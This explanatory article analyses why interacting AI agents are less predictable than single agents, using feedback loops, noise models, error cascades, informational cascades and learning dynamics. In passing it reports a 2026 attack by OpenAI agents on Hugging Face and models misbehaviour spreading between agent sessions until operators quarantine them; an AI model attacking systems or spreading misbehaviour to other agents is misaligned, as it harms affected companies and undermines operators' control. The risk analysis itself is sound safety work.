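# Why groups of interacting AI agents are harder to predict than single agents

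## What it means for a group of AI agents to be unpredictable

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out. Most current agents combine a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text, with software that turns some of that text into actions such as running code, searching the web or sending a message. When one agent's actions affect another's, the two form a multi-agent system. Engineers can test a single agent by giving it many tasks and counting its successes. This works less well for a group because each agent's input depends on what the others produce.

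A one-word change in one agent's output can change what the whole group builds. Suppose three agents build software for an online shop. One writes a plan, another writes code from the plan, and a third reviews the code and sends back comments. If the planning agent writes "Reject orders that have no postcode," the coding agent writes code to discard these orders, the reviewing agent approves it, and the job ends. If the planning agent writes "Flag" instead of "Reject," the program needs somewhere to keep the flagged orders, so the coding agent adds a table to the database. The reviewing agent comments that nothing empties the table, so the coding agent adds a nightly clean-up. The reviewing agent then objects that this would delete orders from paying customers, and the planning agent reads the exchange and adds a screen where staff can correct postcodes by hand. Each agent responded sensibly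 to the text it had, but the two programs differ in their database, their screens and their daily running. Testing the reviewing agent alone on a hundred samples of code would not have shown which code it would receive.

### Context and channels

A model's context is the text it reads before it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Each observation goes into the context, so anything that alters the observation, including another agent, can alter the next plan.

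A single agent does not behave exactly the same way every time. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this random sampling, variation in the underlying computation and sensitivity to prompt wording among the sources of instability. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examines how rounding errors in computer arithmetic can change a model's output. Agents in a group vary in these ways even before they interact. To find out what interaction adds, an experimenter needs a solo baseline, which is how the same agents behave on the same task when they cannot see one another's output.

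Agents can affect one another by sending direct messages, by reading and writing the same files, or by posting to the same board. They can also share an environment, such as a market, without addressing each other. For example, one agent's purchase raises a price, and the price enters the next agent's context. Reid and colleagues count two running copies of the same design as two agents, since each copy has its own context and can act differently. Coupling is the strength and speed with which one agent's output changes what another does. An agent that reads another agent's summary once a day is weakly coupled to that agent, while one that receives every message within a second and acts on it is strongly coupled. The group's topology is the pattern of which agents receive messages from which others.

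Much current use of AI agents involves little coupling between them. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. In customer-service systems with several agents, one typically passed the query and its whole original context to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were an exception, and agents working for different employees could also interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) forecasts much more contact between agents soon, but this is a developer's expectation, and the company says it is very unsure what such contact will look like at scale.

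### Amplifying and damping feedback

The postcode example contains a feedback loop, because the reviewing agent's comments return to the coding agent and change the code under review. A loop amplifies a change if it comes back larger and damps it if it comes back smaller. Suppose two shops' pricing agents are each told to charge 5% more than the other. A price of $10 becomes $10.50, then about $11.03, and after fifty moves it is about $115. If each agent instead moves its price halfway towards the other's, a gap of one dollar shrinks to less than a cent in seven moves. Engineers use the term "loop gain" for the factor by which a small change is multiplied in one trip round the loop.

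Interaction can also steady behaviour. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), pairs of LLM agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Letting the agents exchange messages before play made their strategic behaviour more stable. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and there were only two players, far fewer than in a market of thousands. Still, the result shows that more communication does not always make agents less predictable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* explicitly distinguishes steadiness within a game from agreement between games. An agent could follow one policy through all ten rounds and a different one when the experimenter starts the game again.

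### Three senses of unpredictability

Researchers use "unpredictability" for at least three things they test: how much outcomes vary when they repeat a run, how fast a tiny difference between runs grows, and how poorly tests of single agents predict the group's behavior. A group can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not another.

**Run-to-run unpredictability** is how much a group's outcome varies across repeated runs with the same models, task and settings. Imagine 100 agents choosing between options A and B. If each chooses independently, with a 50% chance of A, the share choosing A has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and about 95 runs in 100 end with a share between 40% and 60%. If instead the first agent chooses at random and the other 99 copy it, the share is either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Over many runs, each agent's average choices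 would be the same in both arrangements, because each agent still picks A half the time. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), outcomes were less predictable in every model under social influence than when the agents chose independently.

**Sensitive dependence** is the growth of a tiny difference in starting conditions into a large difference in outcome. Mathematicians measure it with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories (the successive states of two almost identical systems) move apart. If the gap between them is *d*₀ at the start and *d*ₜ after *t* steps, then while the gap remains small

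*d*ₜ ≈ *d*₀ · e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the exponent. A positive λ means that small gaps grow exponentially, and a negative λ means that they die away. Take an error of one millionth that doubles at every step. Since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, the error reaches about 1 after 20 steps, and λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per step. Better measurement helps surprisingly little here. A thousandfold reduction in the first error delays the same outcome by only about ten steps.

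Sensitivity to small changes is different from variation between runs. A computer simulation with no randomness ends the same way every time it starts from exactly the same state, yet it may have a large Lyapunov exponent, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow quickly. The total for the 100 independent agents varies from run to run, but changing one agent's choice moves it by exactly one.

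Applying the exponent to language models requires care. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats sensitivity to initial conditions as a mark of chaos but notes that chaos is rigorously defined only for deterministic systems. Agents that sample their words at random can diverge even from identical starts. The measured rate of divergence can also depend on how the experimenter measures the distance between two texts. When the report appeared in February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

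In the third sense, a group is unpredictable because **tests of single agents fail** to show how it will behave. This is probably the most practical sense, since developers do most of their testing on single agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a small experiment that shows how a modest fault in one agent can become serious in a chain. The experimenters used GPT-4 to write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step is enough to produce that fall, and a tester who looked at a single rewrite might well accept such a loss. The experiment has limits, since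 the models are old and a request for a humorous version is likely to lose some facts. It also has no feedback loop. The decline was steady on average, so a tester who had measured the loss in one rewrite and knew the length of the chain could have forecast it fairly well.

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) uses the term "interaction uncertainty" for cases where system actions trigger adaptive responses, agents' results depend on one another's reactions, and no agent has a view of the whole. The paper makes the stronger claim that such behaviour cannot be broken down into the behaviour of separate agents. However, the chain of rewrites shows that some group failures can be broken down this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether others can too, since the definition does not settle the question.

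Will Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may lack the properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. In the system cards that developers publish with new models, he found only two evaluations with a multi-agent component: some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

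### Shared causes and coupling

Agents can also fail together without influencing one another. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation may start many instances from one specification, so a single flaw appears in all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the same concern about whole economies, where agents with different names and owners may run on a few similar models trained on overlapping data.

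The 100 agents choosing between A and B could also all make the same choice without seeing one another's choices, if they all ran on the same model and read the same news report. A report that led one agent to choose A would lead them all to choose A, so the share choosing A would again be 0% or 100%, as in the group that copied its first member. An observer who saw only the outcomes could not distinguish the two groups, but an experimenter could do so by closing the channels between agents. The share choosing A in the copying group would return to a spread of 5 points, while the agents reading the same news would still all choose the same option.

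The two causes also have different remedies. Restricting messages can stop an error from spreading, but it does not fix a flaw already present in every copy of a model. For that, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests using a wider range of models and releasing updates gradually. The two causes often mix. Anderson separates misbehaviour that passes from agent to agent from misbehaviour set off by some feature of an environment that many agents share, such as a company's codebase. Such a feature is a shared cause if an outsider put it there, but it is a form of coupling if an agent wrote it, because the agents have then influenced one another through the codebase. Anderson could not yet tell how strong the spread between agents had been in the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the agents that found one another's messages may already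 have been misbehaving.

### Perrow's normal accidents and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in connected systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he classified technologies by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly reaches many others. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes tight coupling in terms of time, as a process that must finish within a certain period once it starts. Perrow's "coupling" is therefore broader than influence between agents, because it includes how little time there is to intervene. For example, there is some time to intervene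 when three coding agents must wait for a person to approve their changes, but very little if that approval step is removed.

Perrow claimed that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal". Adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts and therefore complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells one of his examples. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

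Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, responded by pointing to organisations that did hazardous work but seemed to have very few accidents, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to clear agreement that safety was a priority, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and redundancy. If they were right, good organisation could overcome complexity and tight coupling.

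Dulac and colleagues reject both positions. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Its good record is therefore not a counterexample to a claim about tightly coupled systems. They also object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify, or decouple, and they can prepare for accidents whose causes they have not predicted, as shipbuilders do when they fit lifeboats.

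This last reply seems the strongest of the three for AI agents, because it separates predicting a failure from limiting its damage. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge its drawback, which is that people build tightly coupled systems because these often do more and run more efficiently. The channel that spreads one agent's error also carries the information that makes teamwork worthwhile. Speed makes this trade-off harder, because a failure can pass through a group of agents faster than a person can intervene, as Reid and colleagues warn. Dulac and colleagues also note that components can cause an accident by interacting unsafely even when each works as designed. Testing agents alone can miss these interactions.

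### Network effects and destabilising dynamics

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors for groups of AI agents: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only in the group) and multi-agent security. Two of these are most directly relevant to prediction.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "network effects" to mean that minor changes in the agents, or in who connects to whom, can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. It describes three forms. Errors can grow as they pass between agents, as in the rewritten news articles. The connections can shift, for example when agents come to prefer dealing with other agents over people. Agents built on similar models can also fail together, so the category includes failures that come from a shared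 cause as well as those that come from connections between agents.

Destabilising dynamics arise when systems adapt to one another, producing dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability. The report treats the group as a dynamical system, a set of rules for how quantities change over time, to examine whether those quantities settle, cycle, become chaotic or jump abruptly to a new pattern when some condition changes slightly. This differs from the usual method of game theory, which looks for equilibria, the points at which no player gains by changing course alone. *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation course unit, suggests, as a rough guide, using game theory for a few high-stakes interactions and complex-systems theory for very many interactions that may each matter little.

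If the agents' strategies are fixed, only their actions and the state of the environment change. If the agents learn, their strategies change too, which leaves more room for instability. The report's best-known example of feedback between trading programs is the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs worsened the crash but did not cause it. According to the report, most of the research behind this risk factor concerned small abstract games played by simple AI systems.

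## Theory of feedback between agents that pass messages

The gain of a feedback loop is the product of the responses at each step, so two rules that are harmless separately can create a runaway loop when combined. Two Amazon booksellers were an unusually clear example in 2011, because their pricing rules were simple enough for an onlooker to work out from the prices alone.

### The Amazon price spiral

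The evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, described what happened when a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices. Once a day profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's. One trip round the loop therefore multiplied both prices by

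0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At that gain, a price grows tenfold in about ten rounds (ln 10 / ln 1.268 ≈ 9.7). When Eisen first saw the page, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's, or about $2.20 million, and ten more rounds bring it to $23.70 million. He recorded a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, says he began watching on 8 April, ten days before the peak, which fits one round a day. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because a person had stepped in. A week later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy. Under the original rules, bordeebook's price would have climbed from $134.97 back to the peak in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

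Neither rule is alarming by itself. If a rival's price stays at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and both prices then stay fixed. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and charged extra to cover buying one if an order came in, which is a sensible policy. A tester who tried either rule against a fixed list of prices would have passed it. The prices keep rising only when each depends on the other, and neither rule had a ceiling or accounted for the used copies priced at $35.54.

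The spiral was nevertheless easy to predict. Eisen said he could forecast the prices to five significant digits. If bordeebook's first price had been 1% higher, its peak would also have been 1% higher, so the gap would have grown in dollars but stayed at 1% of the price. A high-gain loop makes the future uncertain only if there is some uncertainty to amplify, and language models add a lot of it.

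### Two agents with noise

Take two agents that each revise a number every round, such as a sales forecast. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the distances of their forecasts from the values they would normally give. Each agent keeps a fraction *a* of its own last deviation, takes on a fraction *c* of the other's, and adds fresh random noise with variance *s*²:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*ᵢ(*t*) + *c*·*x*ⱼ(*t*) + noise.

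The sum and the difference of the two deviations are easier to follow than the deviations themselves. The sum shrinks or grows by a factor of *a* + *c* each round, and the difference by *a* − *c*. A quantity with gain *g* that receives noise of variance *v* settles at a long-run variance *V* where *V* = *g*²*V* + *v*, so *V* = *v*/(1 − *g*²), provided that *g* lies between −1 and 1. Both the sum and the difference receive noise of variance 2*s*². Putting the two back together gives the variance of each agent:

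Var(*x*) = (*s*²/2) · [1/(1 − (*a*+*c*)²) + 1/(1 − (*a*−*c*)²)].

With *a* = 0.5, the results are:

| Coupling *c* | Variance of each agent | Variance of the pair's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 *s*² | 0.67 *s*² |
| 0.2 | 1.53 *s*² | 0.98 *s*² |
| 0.4 | 3.14 *s*² | 2.63 *s*² |
| 0.45 | 5.63 *s*² | 5.13 *s*² |
| 0.5 | no limit | no limit |

The variance grows faster as coupling gets stronger. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.2 adds about 15% to each agent's variance, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 adds about 80%. A developer who extrapolated linearly from weak coupling would badly underestimate the effect of strong coupling. Disturbances also last longer. Without coupling, any disturbance halves in one round. At *c* = 0.4, a disturbance common to both agents loses only a tenth of its size each round and takes between six and seven rounds to halve. At *c* = 0.5 it never fades, so disturbances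 from successive rounds accumulate and the variance rises for as long as the agents keep running.

All of this depends on coupling that comes on top of an agent's reliance on itself. Suppose instead that each agent gives up some of that reliance to make room for the other:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = 0.25·*x*ᵢ(*t*) + 0.25·*x*ⱼ(*t*) + noise.

The gain on the sum is still 0.5, as it was without coupling, and the gain on the difference is now zero. Each agent's variance falls to about 1.17 *s*², below the solo baseline of 1.33 *s*², because each agent now carries forward an average of two independent errors instead of a single error. The agents' forecasts are closer together, but the variance of their average stays at 0.67 *s*², so the coupling helps a user who relies on one agent but not a user who relies on both.

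Even the gain from averaging disappears if both agents have the same noise, as two copies of one model may, because there is then no difference between them to average out. With the replacing kind of coupling, each agent's variance under common noise is 1.33 *s*², the same as it has alone. With added coupling of 0.4, common noise raises the variance from 3.14 *s*² to 5.26 *s*².

Coupling can also be negative, as when each agent leans away from the other's last forecast. At *c* = −0.4 the formula again gives 3.14 *s*² for each agent, because changing the sign of *c* only swaps the roles of the sum and the difference. But the variance of the average drops to about 0.51 *s*², less than without coupling, so the pair's average is easier to predict even though each agent is harder to predict.

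The number of agents also matters if influences add up. If every agent takes on 0.1 of every other agent's deviation and *a* is still 0.5, the largest gain for two agents is 0.6, and the variance stays bounded. For six agents the gain is 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1, and the variance grows without limit, although no single link is stronger. If each agent instead averages what it reads, so that the total weight on others stays at 0.1, the gain is 0.6 for a group of any size. In epidemic models, the outbreak threshold likewise depends on whether contacts add up or each node divides a fixed amount of contact among its neighbours, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) considers this difference equally important for the spread of errors among agents. Whether a language model that reads messages from five other agents adds up their influences or averages them has to be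 measured.

### Errors that spread by branching

Many messages contain claims that the agent reading them may or may not rely on. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. The second condition covers agents that build on an error without repeating it, which a search for the claim's wording would miss.

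Suppose that *k* agents read each adopter's output and each reader adopts the error with probability *p*. One error then produces *kp* new adopters on average, those produce (*kp*)², and so on. While *kp* is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + … = 1/(1 − *kp*).

With four readers, the expected total is 1.7 agents at a 10% chance of adoption, 5 at 20% and 25 at 24%. The variance of the total is *kp*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *kp*)³, so the standard deviation grows even faster than the average, from about 1.3 agents to 9 and then 107 in the same three cases. Close to the threshold, the average is a very poor predictor of how far the next error will spread, because most errors stop almost at once and a few reach hundreds of agents.

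Above the threshold the sum has no finite value, but a large cascade is not certain. With four readers and *p* = 0.3, *kp* is 1.2, and about 60% of errors die out by chance in the early rounds. The other 40% keep spreading until they run short of new readers. An experimenter who released one such error in each of three replicate runs would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no large cascade, and could wrongly conclude that the group was safe.

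Xie and colleagues reach a threshold of the same kind from a model that closely resembles the two noisy agents. They track each agent's probability of holding an error. From one round to the next an agent drops the error with probability δ, through self-correction or outside checking, and each neighbour that holds it passes it on with probability β. While the error is rare, the vector **s** of these probabilities follows

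**s**(*t*+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) **s**(*t*),

where *A* is a table of who reads whom and *I* leaves each agent's own value in place. So 1 − δ plays the part of *a*, and β plays the part of *c*. The growth factor is (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius of the table, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. It is 1 for two agents that read each other and 5 for six agents that all read one another. The error grows when βρ(*A*) is greater than δ. In the paper's own fits δ came out between 0 and 0.025, which would mean that agents almost never dropped an error once they had it and that very little reuse was enough for growth.

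The spectral radius is zero for a chain of agents with no path back to the start, whatever the value of β. Self-sustaining growth requires a loop, so the criterion does not capture the risk that a mistake by the first agent reaches the last when each agent trusts the one before it.

When a behaviour that spreads between agents persists in each one, the time to containment matters as much as the chance of transmission. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the methods of epidemiology to model misbehaviour that passes between agent sessions. An affected session passes its state to successors at a rate λ and recovers at a rate γ, either by correcting itself or because an operator quarantines or resets it. With a single type of session, the basic reproduction number R₀ is λ/γ. If an affected session reaches one new session an hour and stays affected for two hours on average,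 R₀ is 2. Reducing that average to half an hour lowers R₀ to 0.5 without any change to the model or the messages. The expected size of a cascade is finite when R₀ is below 1, but there is some probability of a very large cascade when R₀ is above 1.

According to the same paper, R₀ can't be determined from a test of a single step, because limited numbers of agents, repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and access rules all shift the threshold. Repeated contact is probably the most important of these for small teams, where the same few agents keep reading one another's messages. If an agent has an independent 20% chance of adopting a claim each time it reads it, the chance that it adopts the claim within five readings is 67%. The chance may also change from one reading to the next. In the model in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), the probability of adoption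 rises with the confidence attached to the claim and falls with the reader's disagreement. A claim could start below the threshold, with *kp* at 0.8, and cross it as agents restate the claim with more confidence.

### The informational cascade

In the branching model, agents adopt errors from one another by chance. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, proved that agents can adopt errors from one another even when they weigh their evidence correctly.

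Suppose agents choose one after another between options A and B, each equally likely to be the right one. Each agent has a private clue that points to the right option 60% of the time, independently of the other agents' clues. Each agent sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and its only goal is to choose correctly.

Say that A is right. Agent 1 has only its own clue and follows it. Agent 2 can infer Agent 1's clue from its choice. If Agent 2's clue agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two clues cancel out and Agent 2 tosses a coin. After two agents the possibilities are:

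- both chose A, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48;
- both chose B, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28;
- they disagreed, with probability 0.24.

Now suppose that both chose A but Agent 3's clue points to B. The probability of two choices of A is 0.48 if A is right and 0.28 if B is right, which gives odds of about 1.71 to 1 in favor of A. The clue for B multiplies these odds by 0.4/0.6, reducing them to 1.14 to 1. Agent 3 therefore chooses A against its own evidence, with about 53% confidence. It would also have chosen A if its clue had pointed to A, so Agent 4 learns nothing about the clue from this choice. Agent 4 is then in the same position as Agent 3 and also chooses A, as does every later agent, a pattern called an informational cascade. By the same reasoning, the group locks into B if the first two agents choose B.

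If Agents 1 and 2 disagree, their clues cancel out and Agent 3 chooses as if it were first. The chance that the group is still undecided after ten agents is 0.24⁵, less than one in a thousand. A cascade is therefore almost certain to form, and the chance that it settles on the wrong option is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. For clues with accuracy *q*, the chance of a correct cascade is *q*(*q* + 1)/(2(1 − *q* + *q*²)). More accurate clues make wrong cascades less likely, but even at 80% accuracy about one cascade in seven is wrong.

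An agent acting alone is right 60% of the time, and an agent late in the queue, after watching a thousand predecessors, is right only 63% of the time. If the first 101 agents could instead share their clues and take a majority vote, they would be right about 98% of the time. The group has the information it needs but fails to use it, even though no agent reasons incorrectly.

Choosing in a queue affects predictability more than accuracy. A hundred agents choosing alone make 60 correct choices in every run, give or take five. When the same agents choose in a queue, nearly all are right in 63% of runs and nearly all are wrong in 37%. The outcome depends on the first few clues. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of work on these models, gives the example of four clues that arrive in different orders. Everyone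 adopts if the two clues in favour come first, and everyone rejects if the two against come first.

A cascade is also easy to break because, however long it has lasted, it rests on the evidence of about two agents. If someone publishes one more clue of ordinary quality for B during a cascade on A, the odds on A fall to 1.14 to 1, and the next agent whose own clue points to B will choose B. Observers who had watched a thousand agents agree would probably not expect that so little new evidence could reverse the group.

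Making one agent more accurate can make the group less accurate. Suppose Agent 1's clue is 61% accurate while everyone else's remains at 60%. Agent 2 no longer faces a tie when its clue disagrees, so it defers to Agent 1, and so does the rest of the queue. The group is now right 61% of the time instead of 63%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, which kept the most respected judges from silencing the others. Overconfidence, by contrast, can make the group more accurate. If Agent 2 always trusts its own clue in a tie, the agents behind it can infer that clue from its choice, and the share of correct cascades rises from 63% to 69%. The share of wrong cascades therefore depends on how Agent 2 breaks ties, and is 37% with a coin toss but 31% if it trusts its own clue.

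Abhijit Banerjee published a similar result in 1992 using a different model. In his model, the right answer is a single point on a line from 0 to 1, and an agent earns a reward only if it picks that point exactly. Some agents receive no signal, and the rest receive one that is either exactly right or worthless, without knowing which. An agent that sees a predecessor pick a point therefore has reason to copy it exactly. An early mistake can again lead the whole group to settle on a wrong answer.

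Crowding can limit herding when it makes a popular choice less rewarding. Suppose an agent earns 1 for the right choice but loses 0.1 for each predecessor that made the same choice, as it might when agents queue for the same server. Even agents that are almost certain A is right will switch to B when A's lead gets too large. Eventually they alternate between the two, and A's lead moves between nine and ten. The review describes a similar effect in market models where each purchase raises the price, so copying earlier buyers costs more and traders keep using their own information. In both cases the penalty for following the herd grows with its size, but agents that simply agree on an answer may face no such penalty.

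### How language-model agents differ from the cascade model

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies this theory to language models. It proves that if LLM agents learn from one another's actions and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, they will herd within a finite time, ignoring their private observations. The result applies to real agents only if they behave as the proof assumes, and several of the usual assumptions are doubtful.

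The most obvious difference is that language-model agents exchange reasons as well as choices. A coding agent that rejects a library can say which test failed. In the 1992 model, agents that see all the earlier clues never settle permanently on a wrong answer, because contrary evidence keeps accumulating even while the majority ignores it. But in a version that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, each agent sees all the earlier choices but only the previous agent's clue, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. A team that replaces its discussion with a short summary after each step may be closer to this version than to full disclosure. Some systems share no reasons at all. The song-recommending agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, for example, saw only how many recommendations each song had received.

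Agents can also express degrees of belief, and "A, but I am only 53% sure" reveals more than "A". This matters because a cascade needs choices so coarse that an agent makes the same one whatever its clue. The review calculates how much finer choices help when agents try to get as close as they can to the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. With clues of 70% accuracy, moving from three options to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2. When clues are only 51% accurate, even 49 options do not reduce the error, because agents cluster in the middle of the scale. Stated confidence also helps only if it matches the strength of the evidence.

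Independence is harder to restore. The majority vote of 101 agents works because their errors are unrelated, but agents that run on the same model and have read the same sources may all hold the same misleading clue. If they do, full disclosure only makes them repeat the same argument to each other. Exchanging reasons then doesn't protect against the error and can make it more persuasive.

The assumption of correct reasoning fails in both directions. In the model, Agent 50 knows that most of the 49 choices before it were copies and gives the copies no weight. Jamshidi argues that language-model agents tend to treat agreement between agents as evidence of correctness. An agent that mistook ten matching choices for ten independent clues would compute odds of 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and report 98% confidence when the correct figure is 63%. One contrary clue would no longer change its choice, so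 cascades among such agents would be much less fragile than the theory predicts and harder for an operator to correct with a single announcement.

Other lapses from correct reasoning can help prevent wrong cascades. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that in laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt, most people acted as the model assumes but many did not, and that having some agents who do not follow Bayes' rule can prevent wrong cascades. An agent that sometimes follows its own evidence when it should copy others reveals that evidence to the agents after it. Random sampling of words could have this effect in a language model, but only if the agent's occasional departures tend to favour what it privately knows, since purely random departures would give the other agents no information.

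Tools also affect whether wrong cascades last. Both *How fragile are information cascades?* and the 2021 review report that wrong cascades do not last when some agents can receive arbitrarily strong evidence. An agent that runs the program and sees it crash has evidence almost that strong. But if getting private evidence takes even a little effort, the review shows, Agent 2 copies Agent 1 instead, and so does everyone else. Copying through an unreliable channel then makes the group less accurate than its members would be alone. If Agent 1 is right 60% of the time and each reader receives a summary that reports its choice correctly 95% of the time, the readers are right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of the time. If checking took no effort, each reader would have done better to check for itself.

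Finally, agents in the 1992 model choose once, in a fixed order, and never hear from agents that choose after them. Language-model agents commonly send many messages, which can create a feedback loop with its own gain. For example, an agent may make a guess, see two other agents repeat it, and count their messages as support for it.

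## Theory of agents that keep adapting to one another

The two Amazon booksellers' prices were easy to forecast because the pricing rules stayed the same. Agents that learn revise their rules. If bordeebook had noticed that it sold nothing at 27% above its rival and had tried 10%, profnath's experience of the old rule would have become a poor guide to the new one. This is called the moving-target problem, because each agent's best action depends on what the others currently do, which changes as they learn. Collecting more data does not solve it, because the older data describe strategies that the other agents have since dropped.

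Even in a children's game, learning may not end at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A forecaster therefore can't always predict the outcome by calculating the equilibrium and ignoring how the players learn.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by repeating it. The winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets −1. A tie gives the first player ε and the second −ε, so one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Each player's strategy is a set of three probabilities, which changes according to

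d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ · [(*A***y**)ᵢ − **x**·*A***y**].

Here *x*ᵢ is the probability that the first player chooses move *i*, **y** lists the second player's probabilities, and *A* is the first player's payoff table. The term (*A***y**)ᵢ is what move *i* earns on average against the second player's current strategy, and **x**·*A***y** is what the first player's whole mix of moves earns on average. A move becomes more common if it earns more than the mix and rarer if it earns less. The second player learns by the same equation with its own payoffs.

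In one of the runs, the first player starts with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, and the second with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. With ε = 0, paper earns the first player 0.25 a round while its mix earns −0.12, so its share of paper starts to grow at a rate of 0.37 per unit of time. The second player's best move is rock, which earns 0.48 while its mix earns 0.12, so it shifts towards rock at almost the same rate. Because paper beats rock, the more the first player shifts towards paper, the less rock earns the second player.

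The only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but the learners never approach it. When ε = 0, they circle it in regular loops. Sato and colleagues also computed Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths separate, at higher values of ε. They used five starting points that differed only in how the first player split half of its play between paper and scissors. At ε = 0.25, the starts with 1%, 2% and 3% paper had largest exponents of about 0.049, 0.035 and 0.017, while those with 4% and 5% had exponents of practically zero. An exponent of 0.049 means that the gap between two nearby paths doubles about every 14 units of time. At ε = 0.5, four of the five starts led to chaos. There are regular paths arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so no measurement of the starting point, however precise, can always show which kind will follow.

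Sato and colleagues suggest that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or behave chaotically, because if one player's strategy moves in a regular loop, an opponent that can extrapolate will exploit it. This remains a conjecture, and the players they studied are simple, with perfect memory and no noise.

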